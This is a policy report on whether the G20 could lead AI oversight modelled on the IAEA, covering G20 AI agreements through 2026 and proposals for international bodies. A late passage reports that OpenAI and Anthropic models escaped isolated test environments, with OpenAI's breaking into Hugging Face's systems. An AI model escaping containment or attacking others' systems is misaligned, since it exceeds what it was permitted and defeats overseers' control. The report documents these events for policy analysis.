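# Could the G20 lead international oversight of AI? Feasibility and comparison with the IAEA

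## What are the G20 and the IAEA, and what could AI oversight mean?

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that governments agree on how states and companies should develop the most capable AI systems, and have some way to check whether everyone complies. Those who propose it usually model it on an existing institution. *The G20 and Global AI Governance* (Radu, 2024) lists six that scholars and policymakers discussed in 2023, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Radu, a scholar of digital policy at Oxford, looks to the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, to help coordinate the scattered AI initiatives that already exist.

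The G20 is a yearly series of meetings, while the IAEA is an organisation with a founding treaty, employees and inspectors. Anyone who wants the G20 to lead something like an IAEA for AI has to explain how a series of meetings would produce such an organisation.

### How the G20 works

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Presidents and prime ministers have also met since 2008, when the global financial crisis required decisions at their level. The members are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. According to the G20's website under the 2025 presidency, members account for around 85% of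 world GDP and about two-thirds of world population. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, puts the population share at 80%. The difference probably depends on whether the count includes every country in the African Union.

The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. It issues a text only if no member objects, so the wording tends to settle at what the most reluctant member will accept. The resulting declarations carry political weight but create no legal duty. Twenty of the 21 members answered a survey for the *G20@20 Review* (2025), the South African G20 Presidency's assessment of the forum's first full cycle of presidencies. Of those, 80% found the current level of informality appropriate, and 35% thought the G20 had not been effective at carrying out what it had already agreed. Some members argued that the G20 reaches consensus because its commitments are not binding. If they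 are right, a G20 that could enforce its AI commitments would agree on fewer of them.

One country holds the G20 presidency each year, hosts the meetings and sets the agenda. The 19 member countries are divided into five groups of at most four, and the presidency rotates among the groups. The European Union and the African Union belong to no group and never host. The previous, current and next hosts form a "troika" to maintain continuity, but fewer than half of the members told the South African G20 Presidency that the troika works well for following up on past commitments.

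The host has wide discretion, as the 2026 US presidency shows. The United States took over on 1 December 2025 and announced three themes in the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025): fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy supply, and new technologies. Sidiropoulos's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (2025) describes this agenda as narrow. The United States also excluded South Africa, a full member, from its first preparatory meeting, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026). The G20 has no charter under which South Africa could have contested this. A host can also publish a statement on its own authority. The US Treasury Department's *Chair's Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026), issued after finance ministers met in April, reports concerns raised by "many members", which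 carries less weight than a position adopted by all of them. Leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14–15 December 2026, and the United Kingdom hosts next. A ten-year G20 programme on AI would therefore need the continued interest of ten successive hosts.

Below the leaders, work runs on two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks handle the finance track, which covers fiscal and monetary policy, financial regulation and international tax. The sherpa track, named after the leaders' personal envoys, or sherpas, covers most other subjects, including trade, health, energy and the digital economy. According to the South African institute SAIIA, officials from the relevant ministries meet in working groups on each track, together with guest countries and international organisations. By November 2025 the sherpa track had 15 working groups and the finance track had six. The Heinrich Böll Foundation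 notes that the host often coordinates more than 60 ministerial and working group meetings a year, with no standing staff to help.

The G20 handles AI in its sherpa track, mostly in the Digital Economy Working Group. Its best record, however, is in the finance track. Members rate the G20 as highly effective on financial policy and tax, but their view of its work on newer subjects is more mixed. They also want it to concentrate on economic growth. Leaders do sometimes discuss security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they dealt with a covert Iranian nuclear plant at the 2009 summit and a partial ceasefire in Syria in 2017. But they were responding to particular crises, and neither case turned the G20 into a standing security body.

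The G20 has no employees, so between summits it mostly asks organisations that do to carry out its work. The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which G20 leaders launched in 2022. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hosts a G20 system for sharing information about food markets. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, leaders also created the Financial Stability Board, which works on the stability of the financial system. Three-quarters of members think that international organisations monitor commitments well when the G20 gives them the job. "G20-led" oversight of AI could therefore mean that leaders agree on a task and give it to another body, existing or new, rather than the G20 doing the overseeing itself. That body would need its own mandate, money and experts.

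### The IAEA in outline

The IAEA has had all of these for decades. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in 1957, and its headquarters are in Vienna. It has 2,500 staff and 180 member states, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. Its revenue in 2024 was €724.1 million, including €423.3 million in assessed contributions, the dues that each member owes. In 2025, its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Even with a treaty, members do not always pay on time. The European Union's *EU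 Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

### Frontier AI, compute, FLOP and model weights

Nuclear inspectors look for certain materials in certain quantities, but what AI oversight would cover takes a little more explaining.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, whereas older systems did one job each. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An agreement that named particular models would become outdated about as quickly.

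*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train AI models (the stage at which a model learns from data) or to run them afterwards. Developers measure the total for a training run in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if it ran continuously for 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

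Negotiators can write a count of this kind into a rule, for example that developers must report any training run above a certain total. However, Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. To the extent that better training methods account for that fall, a limit fixed in FLOP lets through more capable models every year unless someone lowers it.

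*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. They make up the model and fit in a file. Someone who copies the file has the model without repeating the training, although running it still takes compute.

### Four levels of oversight

"Oversight" can mean anything from a paragraph in a communiqué to inspections of data centres. The table sets out four levels of oversight and what a member state would have to do under each.

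| Level | What a member state gives up or allows | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | It puts its name to a text. It keeps full control of its laws and discloses nothing. | G20 High-Level Principles on Bioeconomy (2024) |
| Coordination and incident reporting | It passes on information about accidents and misuse, including some that its companies would prefer to keep private. | Agricultural Market Information System, on food markets |
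| Common standards with peer review | It brings its own rules into line with an agreed standard and lets other members assess, usually in public, how well it applies them. | Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering |
| Inspection with consequences | It admits outside inspectors to sites and records, and accepts in advance that a violation will cost it something. | IAEA safeguards |

The demands on governments rise unevenly from one form of oversight to the next. A government gives up very little by agreeing to principles. Incident reporting requires some power over companies, because a government can report only what its developers tell it. Common standards limit a government's freedom to regulate as it likes or to leave a field unregulated, and a government opposed to new AI rules will feel this loss most. Inspection adds a security problem, because inspectors may learn things that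 a rival state would like to know.

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which such a regime would cover, arrange existing institutions in a similar order. They rank self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, as the least intrusive. Bodies that monitor national regulation, such as the Financial Action Task Force and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), come next. The most intrusive is the inspection of large data centres, which they compare in part to IAEA safeguards. They expect consensus to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

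Radu sorts AI initiatives by legal force, from declarations and guidelines, through standing bodies and monitoring tools, to treaties and legislation. Of the 28 she examined in 2024, 11 were indices or observatories that track developments, and only two were binding law: the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights. Although the convention is a treaty, it gives parties some choice in how they meet their obligations and relies on their own periodic reports. A binding instrument can thus give outsiders little access to information, so calling for a treaty does not settle which of the four levels a proposal belongs to.

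### What "feasible" means

Whether a G20-led framework is feasible comes down to three tests, and a proposal can pass one of them and fail the next.

- **Agreement:** would the states that matter sign up, above all those whose companies build frontier AI?
- **Verification:** could an outside party check that a state or company does what it has promised?
- **Consequences:** would a violation cost the violator anything?

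An international convention bans biological weapons without a system to verify compliance, and Ho and colleagues cite it as a case where negotiations over verification did not succeed. The G20 has had monitoring with few consequences for violations. During the financial crisis, its members pledged not to create new barriers to trade and investment, and leaders asked the World Trade Organization and two other bodies to report regularly on any restrictions. These reports could identify members that had broken the pledge, but the pledge, like other G20 commitments, was not binding, so those members risked little more than embarrassment.

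The tests also affect one another. Stricter inspection makes some governments less willing to join because they fear for their secrets. But weak inspection can also deter governments. Ho and colleagues point out that states may refuse a high-stakes agreement because they suspect others of cheating undetected. Whether governments would agree therefore depends on what the agreement requires, and of whom. They may readily accept shared principles but refuse inspection, or accept inspection only if their rivals are inspected too.

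Oversight could carry consequences without a court or a sanctions committee. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI or computing resources could depend on taking part. States could also restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification under ICAO rules. Because each government would apply such measures at its own border, they would suit a forum like the G20, which has no enforcement arm, but somebody would still have to decide which countries qualified for certification.

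## What has the G20 agreed on AI?

G20 members have written about AI under every presidency since China's in 2016. They have agreed on aims but have not accepted a duty to report to one another or to let outsiders check what they do. The texts still differ, often in small choices of wording, such as whether ministers "reaffirm" an earlier promise or only "acknowledge" it.

### From Osaka to Johannesburg, 2019–2025

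Later presidencies keep returning to the G20 AI Principles, which leaders endorsed at their Osaka summit in 2019. Japan, the host, drew them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The G20 version therefore brought in governments outside the OECD, including those of China and Russia. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, list the five principles:

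- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

G20 leaders called the principles non-binding and committed to a "human-centred approach" guided by them. Almost any national policy would meet that commitment, and the leaders assigned no one to judge whether a policy did.

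In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 leaders acknowledged a document that described national policies based on the principles. In 2021, under Italy's presidency, they welcomed another on helping small firms adopt AI. A ministry designing its own policy could learn from these examples, but each government described its own policies and no other member assessed them, as peer review would require.

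In New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles, said they would try to share information on their approaches to using AI, and favoured regulation that encourages innovation while taking account of risks. They also promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". This promise commits members only to keep talking, so a member could break it only by withdrawing from the discussions.

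Brazil continued this approach in 2024. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, quotes a pledge from that year's documents to "leverage AI for good and for all". He also notes passages on biased algorithms in hiring and promotion, a more specific harm than the unspecified "risks" in the New Delhi commitment.

South Africa ran an AI Task Force during its 2025 G20 presidency. The task force produced only a chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). According to the statement, participants acknowledged the need for global cooperation but affirmed that jurisdictions are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI. The task force's practical results were voluntary. They included a platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, called AI for Africa, and a UNESCO facility that helps governments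 write technology policy.

The United States then stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The leaders who attended adopted a declaration by consensus, according to PTI's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability key pillars of inclusive growth, says G20 Declaration* (2025). SAIIA's *The US G20 Presidency* concludes that a member cannot veto a G20 text by staying away. That improves the forum's chances of survival, but it helps less with AI, because most of the leading developers are American and a text without the United States would leave out the government best placed to make them comply.

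### A smaller agenda in 2026

When the United States took over the presidency, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a "New G20" with only four working groups (Global Summitry Project, *Something of a Contradiction*), far fewer than the year before. Climate finance and inequality dropped off the core agenda, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, but AI stayed on it. By July, unnamed sources were complaining that Washington had hollowed out the agenda, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*.

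The main meeting on AI took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Beforehand, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to build any new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters from the meeting that US officials pressed members not to create rules for AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

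Ministers agreed on three texts: the Carolina Principles, a longer ministerial statement and a set of AI Prosperity Objectives.

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) list 24 aims in three groups: seven on research, eight on testing and commercialisation, and nine on adoption. They do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Each group opens with "We aim to", and ministers added that governments should apply the principles flexibly, in line with their own laws and circumstances. Most of the aims concern money and procedure, such as simpler grant applications, public procurement that favours new products, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a supervised trial.

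The aims that matter most for oversight are in the group on adoption. Members aim to apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate". For example, a medical regulator would handle AI in medical devices. They also aim to update rules that no longer fit the technology, and to reserve new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They intend to weigh what is lost when a useful product is adopted late or never. Cooperation between countries comes last on the list, and the ministers describe it as voluntary.

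In their statement, the G20 ministers address AI by name under six headings: innovation policy, public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. They call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while leaving room for international discussions. They acknowledge the 2019 AI Principles, a weaker verb than the "reaffirm" used in 2023, although South Africa's task force had already used "acknowledge". On standards, they expect consumers to decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. They also encourage work on the science of measuring AI, which any future verification system would need, but they do not connect this work to oversight.

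Texts from the Brazilian and South African presidencies referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, while in Chapel Hill ministers wrote "secure and trustworthy". The word "safety" occurs once in the three documents, in a passage on how AI could help trading partners compare test data. Ministers do mention protecting people from risks, so the omission of "safe" may not be a change of policy, though it fits an agenda built around growth.

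The **AI Prosperity Objectives** are nine aims of the G20 ministers, all concerning skills and jobs, such as training certificates, apprenticeships, AI teaching in schools and retraining. One encourages members to share information voluntarily on workforce training and on good practice in adopting AI. Companies, universities and research institutions can support the objectives through a separate AI Prosperity Compact, which is also voluntary.

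### Did the G20 tell members not to create AI regulators?

Many readers will have learned of the Chapel Hill agreement from reports that it opposed new AI regulators. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the Carolina Principles as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. The headline of TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) gives the same impression. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* stays closer to the text and quotes some of it. The table compares the reports' main claims with the wording ministers agreed.

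| Press account of the Principles | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Governments should avoid new regulatory bodies for AI (Business Standard) | No such line. Members aim to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate". |
| Governments should rely on existing rules rather than create new requirements (MeriTalk) | Partly accurate. New regulation remains possible for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. |
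| Rules should focus on demonstrated harms, not hypothetical risks (TechRepublic) | No such line. Standards should reflect, where appropriate, a balance of risks and opportunities. |
| Governments should count the cost of delay (Business Standard) | Accurate. Members aim to consider the cost of "delayed or forgone adoption". |

The first claim matches what the United States requested before the meeting, and reporters may have presented the request as the result. The third closely resembles a remark made in Chapel Hill by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who urged governments to regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm.

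Under the agreed wording, each government decides for itself when existing law falls short and may fill any gap with a new rule or agency. The ministers did not rule out an international body, but anyone who proposes one to the G20 now has to argue against a recent text in which every minister present treated governance as a national matter and cooperation as optional.

### What China, Russia and the EU endorsed

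Neither the Principles nor the statement lists its signatories. Both begin "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the British government's notice on the G20 statement also attributes it to the ministers who met there. The claim of unanimity comes from the host country's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick of the United States, who said "We had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 20 members without South Africa, which the United States has excluded this year, but Lutnick did not say how he had counted.

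Business Standard reported that China and Russia were among the supporters. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, attended for the EU. All three supported aims that they may pursue in their own way and within their own laws. The EU did not agree to weaken its AI Act, and China and Russia did not agree to adopt American rules or open their developers to outsiders. Governments with very different AI laws could all accept the text because it did not require them to change those laws.

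The EU gave its support but did not consider the subject closed. In an interview after the meeting, Virkkunen said that governments should prepare together for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models, though she added that agreement among so many countries is not easy. The Next Web reported that, in the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Chapel Hill texts contain no joint response to either warning.

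### Atlanta and Miami

The G20's foreign ministers ended their meeting in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October without a joint text. Rubio instead issued a chair's statement that recorded no agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026). Diplomats told the Associated Press, whose report the newspaper carried, that a chair's statement had long been the plan. They saw no prospect of a common line on Russia's war in Ukraine, the US-Israeli war against Iran, American tariffs or Chinese moves in the South China Sea. Rubio cancelled the traditional group photograph after European diplomats objected to appearing with Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov.

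AI played a small part in the Atlanta meeting. The summary of the chair's statement in Anews' *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (2026) covers energy, supply chains, shipping lanes, food and Ebola, and mentions technology mostly as a source of demand for power and minerals. At a side meeting, countries disagreed over what to call AI. President Trump had ordered the US government to call it "Super Intelligence", and the term appeared six times in a joint statement with Australia, India and Japan, each time with a footnote explaining that it meant artificial intelligence in those three countries. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a possible system far more capable than any human, so an international text that used the US term without a footnote could leave its scope unclear.

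Within two months, G20 ministers had agreed on how to promote technology but failed to agree on security. Oversight of frontier AI has elements of both. Rules on testing or product standards resemble what ministers discussed in Chapel Hill, while inspecting data centres or responding to an AI-driven attack on another member would be closer to the security issues discussed in Atlanta.

The United States plans to present the Carolina Principles for formal adoption at the leaders' summit on 14 and 15 December, which Trump will host at his golf resort in Doral. Adoption would add the endorsement of heads of government to that of ministers, but would not make the principles binding. Rubio expects delegations from 34 countries, including guests, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). The Romanian newspaper, citing Reuters, adds that Washington has not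 invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Their absence matters for any G20 plan on AI because the G20 relies on such organisations to carry out its decisions.

Trump has said that Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), and Lavrov is to lead the Russian delegation. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* reports that Trump does not expect Vladimir Putin to attend.

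On 4 December, it was still uncertain whether the leaders would issue a joint declaration. Bazanov and Kostina (2026), in *Заключить контакт*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that members were divided over trade because the United States wanted to rewrite world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and others objected. AI does not seem to be the obstacle, but if leaders put everything into a single declaration, the tariff dispute could also delay the text on technology. The ministers' endorsement would stand in any case.

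### Do the words change anything?

Turobov, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, thinks the G20's record deserves more credit than it gets. His project examined 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. He reports finding no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He believes members have deliberately kept AI separate from their other disputes, even during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. In his view, they can also use the wording they have built up as a reference for aligning their rules later.

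Turobov's evidence supports a weaker claim. His article does not explain how the project selected the documents or decided which passages concerned AI governance. The choice of passages could affect the result considerably, since he accepts that members acknowledged competition in economic and security matters. The G20's drafting process would also produce the same finding, because the United States and China must both approve every sentence and neither is likely to accept one that casts it as a rival. Over the same years, the United States was restricting China's access to the most advanced chips.

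Turobov acknowledges that members have barely addressed the ownership of AI, the distribution of its profits or market power, and that practical collaboration may be limited. His sample ends before the US presidency of the G20. In Chapel Hill, ministers listed stronger "national competitiveness" among the purposes of their technology policies. This is much milder than talk of an arms race, but it shows that competition is no longer entirely absent from the G20's language on AI.

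The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members do what they promised. For Raina and Batra's report, its analysts tracked the New Delhi commitment on AI from 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. They split the commitment into two parts, promoting international cooperation and furthering discussions on international governance. A member scored +1 if it had acted on both, 0 if it had only promoted cooperation, and −1 if it had done neither. All 20 members assessed, including China, Russia, the United States and the EU, scored +1, for an average of 100%. The group did not score the African Union, which joined the G20 at that summit.

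A perfect score was easy to earn because analysts could count a verbal reaffirmation as an action, and the action did not have to be new. Argentina's evidence includes a seminar on AI and web accessibility, a regional conference, and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024. The General Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, so nearly every G20 member could have cited it. The scores show that governments kept discussing AI governance in 2023 and 2024, but they cannot show that the G20 was the reason or that any developer changed what it did.

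### Which level of oversight the G20 has reached

The G20 has reached the lowest of the four levels of oversight, shared principles. It has taken a few small steps towards the second, coordination and incident reporting. In New Delhi, leaders said they would try to share information on their approaches to using AI, and in Chapel Hill, ministers encouraged voluntary exchanges on training, AI adoption and supply chains. None of this requires governments to tell each other about AI accidents or misuse.

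Members have not come close to the upper two levels. The Carolina Principles include support for international standards, but ministers did not choose a standard for AI or agree to assess one another against one. The closest thing to a review of members' conduct is the scoring by researchers in Toronto, and governments are not obliged to answer them.

G20 members could go a little further by promising to notify one another of serious AI incidents, such as the attacks that Virkkunen raised in September. That promise would leave each member free to regulate AI as it liked, but the ministers in Chapel Hill did not include it in any of their three texts.

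## Who has proposed an international AI oversight body, and what would it do?

Researchers, companies, UN officials and heads of government have proposed going further than the G20 has. Many of them want "an IAEA for AI", but some mean a body that publishes safety standards, while others mean one that inspects data centres or decides who may buy chips. Only one of the main proposals would have the G20 run the body.

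### Proposals close to the G20

*Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2020) proposed a permanent G20 committee with its own charter. Think 20 (T20), a network of think tanks that advises each G20 presidency, produced the paper for Saudi Arabia's presidency. Heads of state and government would meet on the committee with selected representatives from outside government, and its co-chairs would change every year. An observatory would track AI risks and warn of them early, and a separate secretariat would bring in civil society groups and countries outside the G20.

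The committee would identify where existing rules overlap, conflict or leave gaps, rather than write new ones. It would also pass tasks to other international organisations and perhaps prepare treaties. Jelinek and colleagues wanted it to cover AI security as well, although they accepted that the G20 does not usually deal with security. They considered direct enforcement powers neither feasible nor desirable, so their committee belongs at the level of coordination.

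Even this would need consensus and money, and they expected resistance from members that oppose reforming the G20 and from large companies that value their informal access to it. They therefore suggested starting with a lighter Coordinating Forum, which would require no reform and in which members would take part voluntarily but regularly. South Africa's AI Task Force was probably the closest the G20 has come to such a forum. A chartered committee looks even harder to set up, because most members are content with the G20's informality.

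The T20 returned to the subject under India's G20 presidency, recommending that the G20 lead efforts to give the Global South a larger part in global AI governance (T20, 2023). This recommendation addresses participation in rule-making but does not specify who would check compliance. In 2024, under Brazil's presidency, T20 researchers assessed existing institutions that might offer lessons for AI governance, including ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force and the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure.

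Another proposal draws on the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes a Geotechnology Stability Board, which Ian Bremmer, the consultancy's president, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that August. With support from national regulators and international standard-setters, the board would look for weaknesses that AI could expose across many countries at once and coordinate crisis responses. It would work closely with the largest technology companies, which Eurasia Group compares to banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system.

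Eurasia Group leaves verification to a separate regime, and the board would not inspect anyone. That regime would be closer to Cold War arms control. Its members, the United States, China and their largest technology companies, would try to stop dangerous systems from spreading, for example by monitoring advanced chips and data centres. A scientific panel convened by the UN would assess the risks. Eurasia Group does not state a role for the G20 in any of these bodies.

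The comparison with finance is also imperfect because the Financial Stability Board can draw on central banks and supervisors that already examine banks, while few countries have an agency with similar powers over frontier AI developers. The Carolina Principles give governments little reason to create one. Until more governments do, the officials on a stability board for AI would know rather little about the companies they discuss.

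### The IAEA as a model, 2023–2024

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They described an international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, without specifying its powers, but noted that only member states could create one.

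In October 2023, on the eve of the first AI safety summit, AI and policy experts published an open letter calling for a treaty. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, and Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese expert on AI governance. They wanted a global limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, a joint laboratory for safety research, and a commission to monitor compliance as the IAEA does. The treaty would forbid training runs above the limit, which goes further than OpenAI's proposal, under which large projects could have continued with supervision.

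Ho and colleagues separated the jobs that other authors had combined. They proposed four institutions:

- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would establish what scientists agree on about risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
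- A **Frontier AI Collaborative**, a partnership of governments and companies, would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
- An **AI Safety Project** would provide leading researchers with models and compute for work on safety.

They cite the IAEA as a precedent for the Governance Organization, along with ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force. They also cite the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for reactors, as a precedent for the Collaborative. The two proposed bodies would need quite different staff and powers, since the Governance Organization would supervise developers while the Collaborative would distribute technology.

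Ho and colleagues considered monitoring necessary for managing rivalry between states but only possibly necessary for ensuring that developers build and use AI safely. They thought politics could distort the Commission's findings, and that the Governance Organization might struggle to attract members and keep its standards up to date. They also thought the Collaborative might spread technology that people could misuse, and that the Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need their work. They left open whether governments should create new organisations or adapt existing ones.

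Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It consists of four arrangements that build on one another, and in each, governments or companies gain access to advanced chips by taking part.

Belfield starts with national law, which would require developers to notify their government before a very large training run. The threshold is currently 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which the hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach. Runs above it would face extra scrutiny rather than the ban in the treaty proposal. As risks grew, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. They would have to protect their model weights from theft, report on large data centres and share the results of their safety tests. Independent evaluators would later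 run safety tests too.

Auditors could look for unreported training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Governments could stop companies that refuse this oversight from accumulating the chips they need.

Belfield cited a US executive order as one of the rules that already used a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

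An **International AI Agency** would then align the national systems and monitor them. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and operate safeguards. Belfield expects it to grow out of international AI summits and the network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would start by evaluating frontier models, as they already do. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the summits, monitor each other's compliance, and eventually try inspecting data centres. China was not in the network when Belfield wrote, so its membership would need a separate negotiation.

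As a penalty, Belfield's proposed **Secure Chips Agreement** would bar states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Belfield compares it to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Governments would first register each chip under a unique identity. They would then track who held it, check holdings through random audits and later add security features to the chip itself.

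Belfield argues that exporters could make this work because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each type of good that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. However, the threat would be least effective against the United States, since American companies design most of the chips.

Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a **public-private partnership**, at sites with strict security. They would begin with a pilot, gradually absorb other projects and leave agreements with adversaries until last. Belfield thinks this would be less adversarial than a race between companies or states. China may disagree, because it could not join the project at the outset and the agency would have grown out of cooperation among US allies.

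Belfield expects this to take years or decades. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more compute. He accepts that there would be much less reason to adopt the scheme if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites.

### The incidents and proposals of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MeriTalk reported that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration on 30 July for an independent investigation. Anthropic, another leading developer, announced that its models had also broken out of test environments. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)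 counts these announcements among the events that intensified the debate on regulation, and reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". Within three months, groups of national leaders and scientists had cited such incidents in calls for an international body.

In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. So far the July attack has not had that effect in the G20, although ministers met in Chapel Hill only about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. They may not have seen the attack as a crisis, or the host's opposition to new institutions may have mattered more.

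In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led body with China as a possible member. He thought it could grow out of links between the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Fox Business's *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* Lehane compared the body to the IAEA, which Fox Business described as setting safety standards for nuclear energy and having China as a member. The article doesn't mention the powers to inspect and restrict that OpenAI's leaders had described in 2023.

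*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global standards for frontier and self-improving AI. The company again wanted the government to use CAISI and work with other countries, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). OpenAI would have to meet these standards itself and has an obvious interest in an American institution taking the lead, but it is much less clear why China would accept that arrangement.

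The best-known proposal among governments is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

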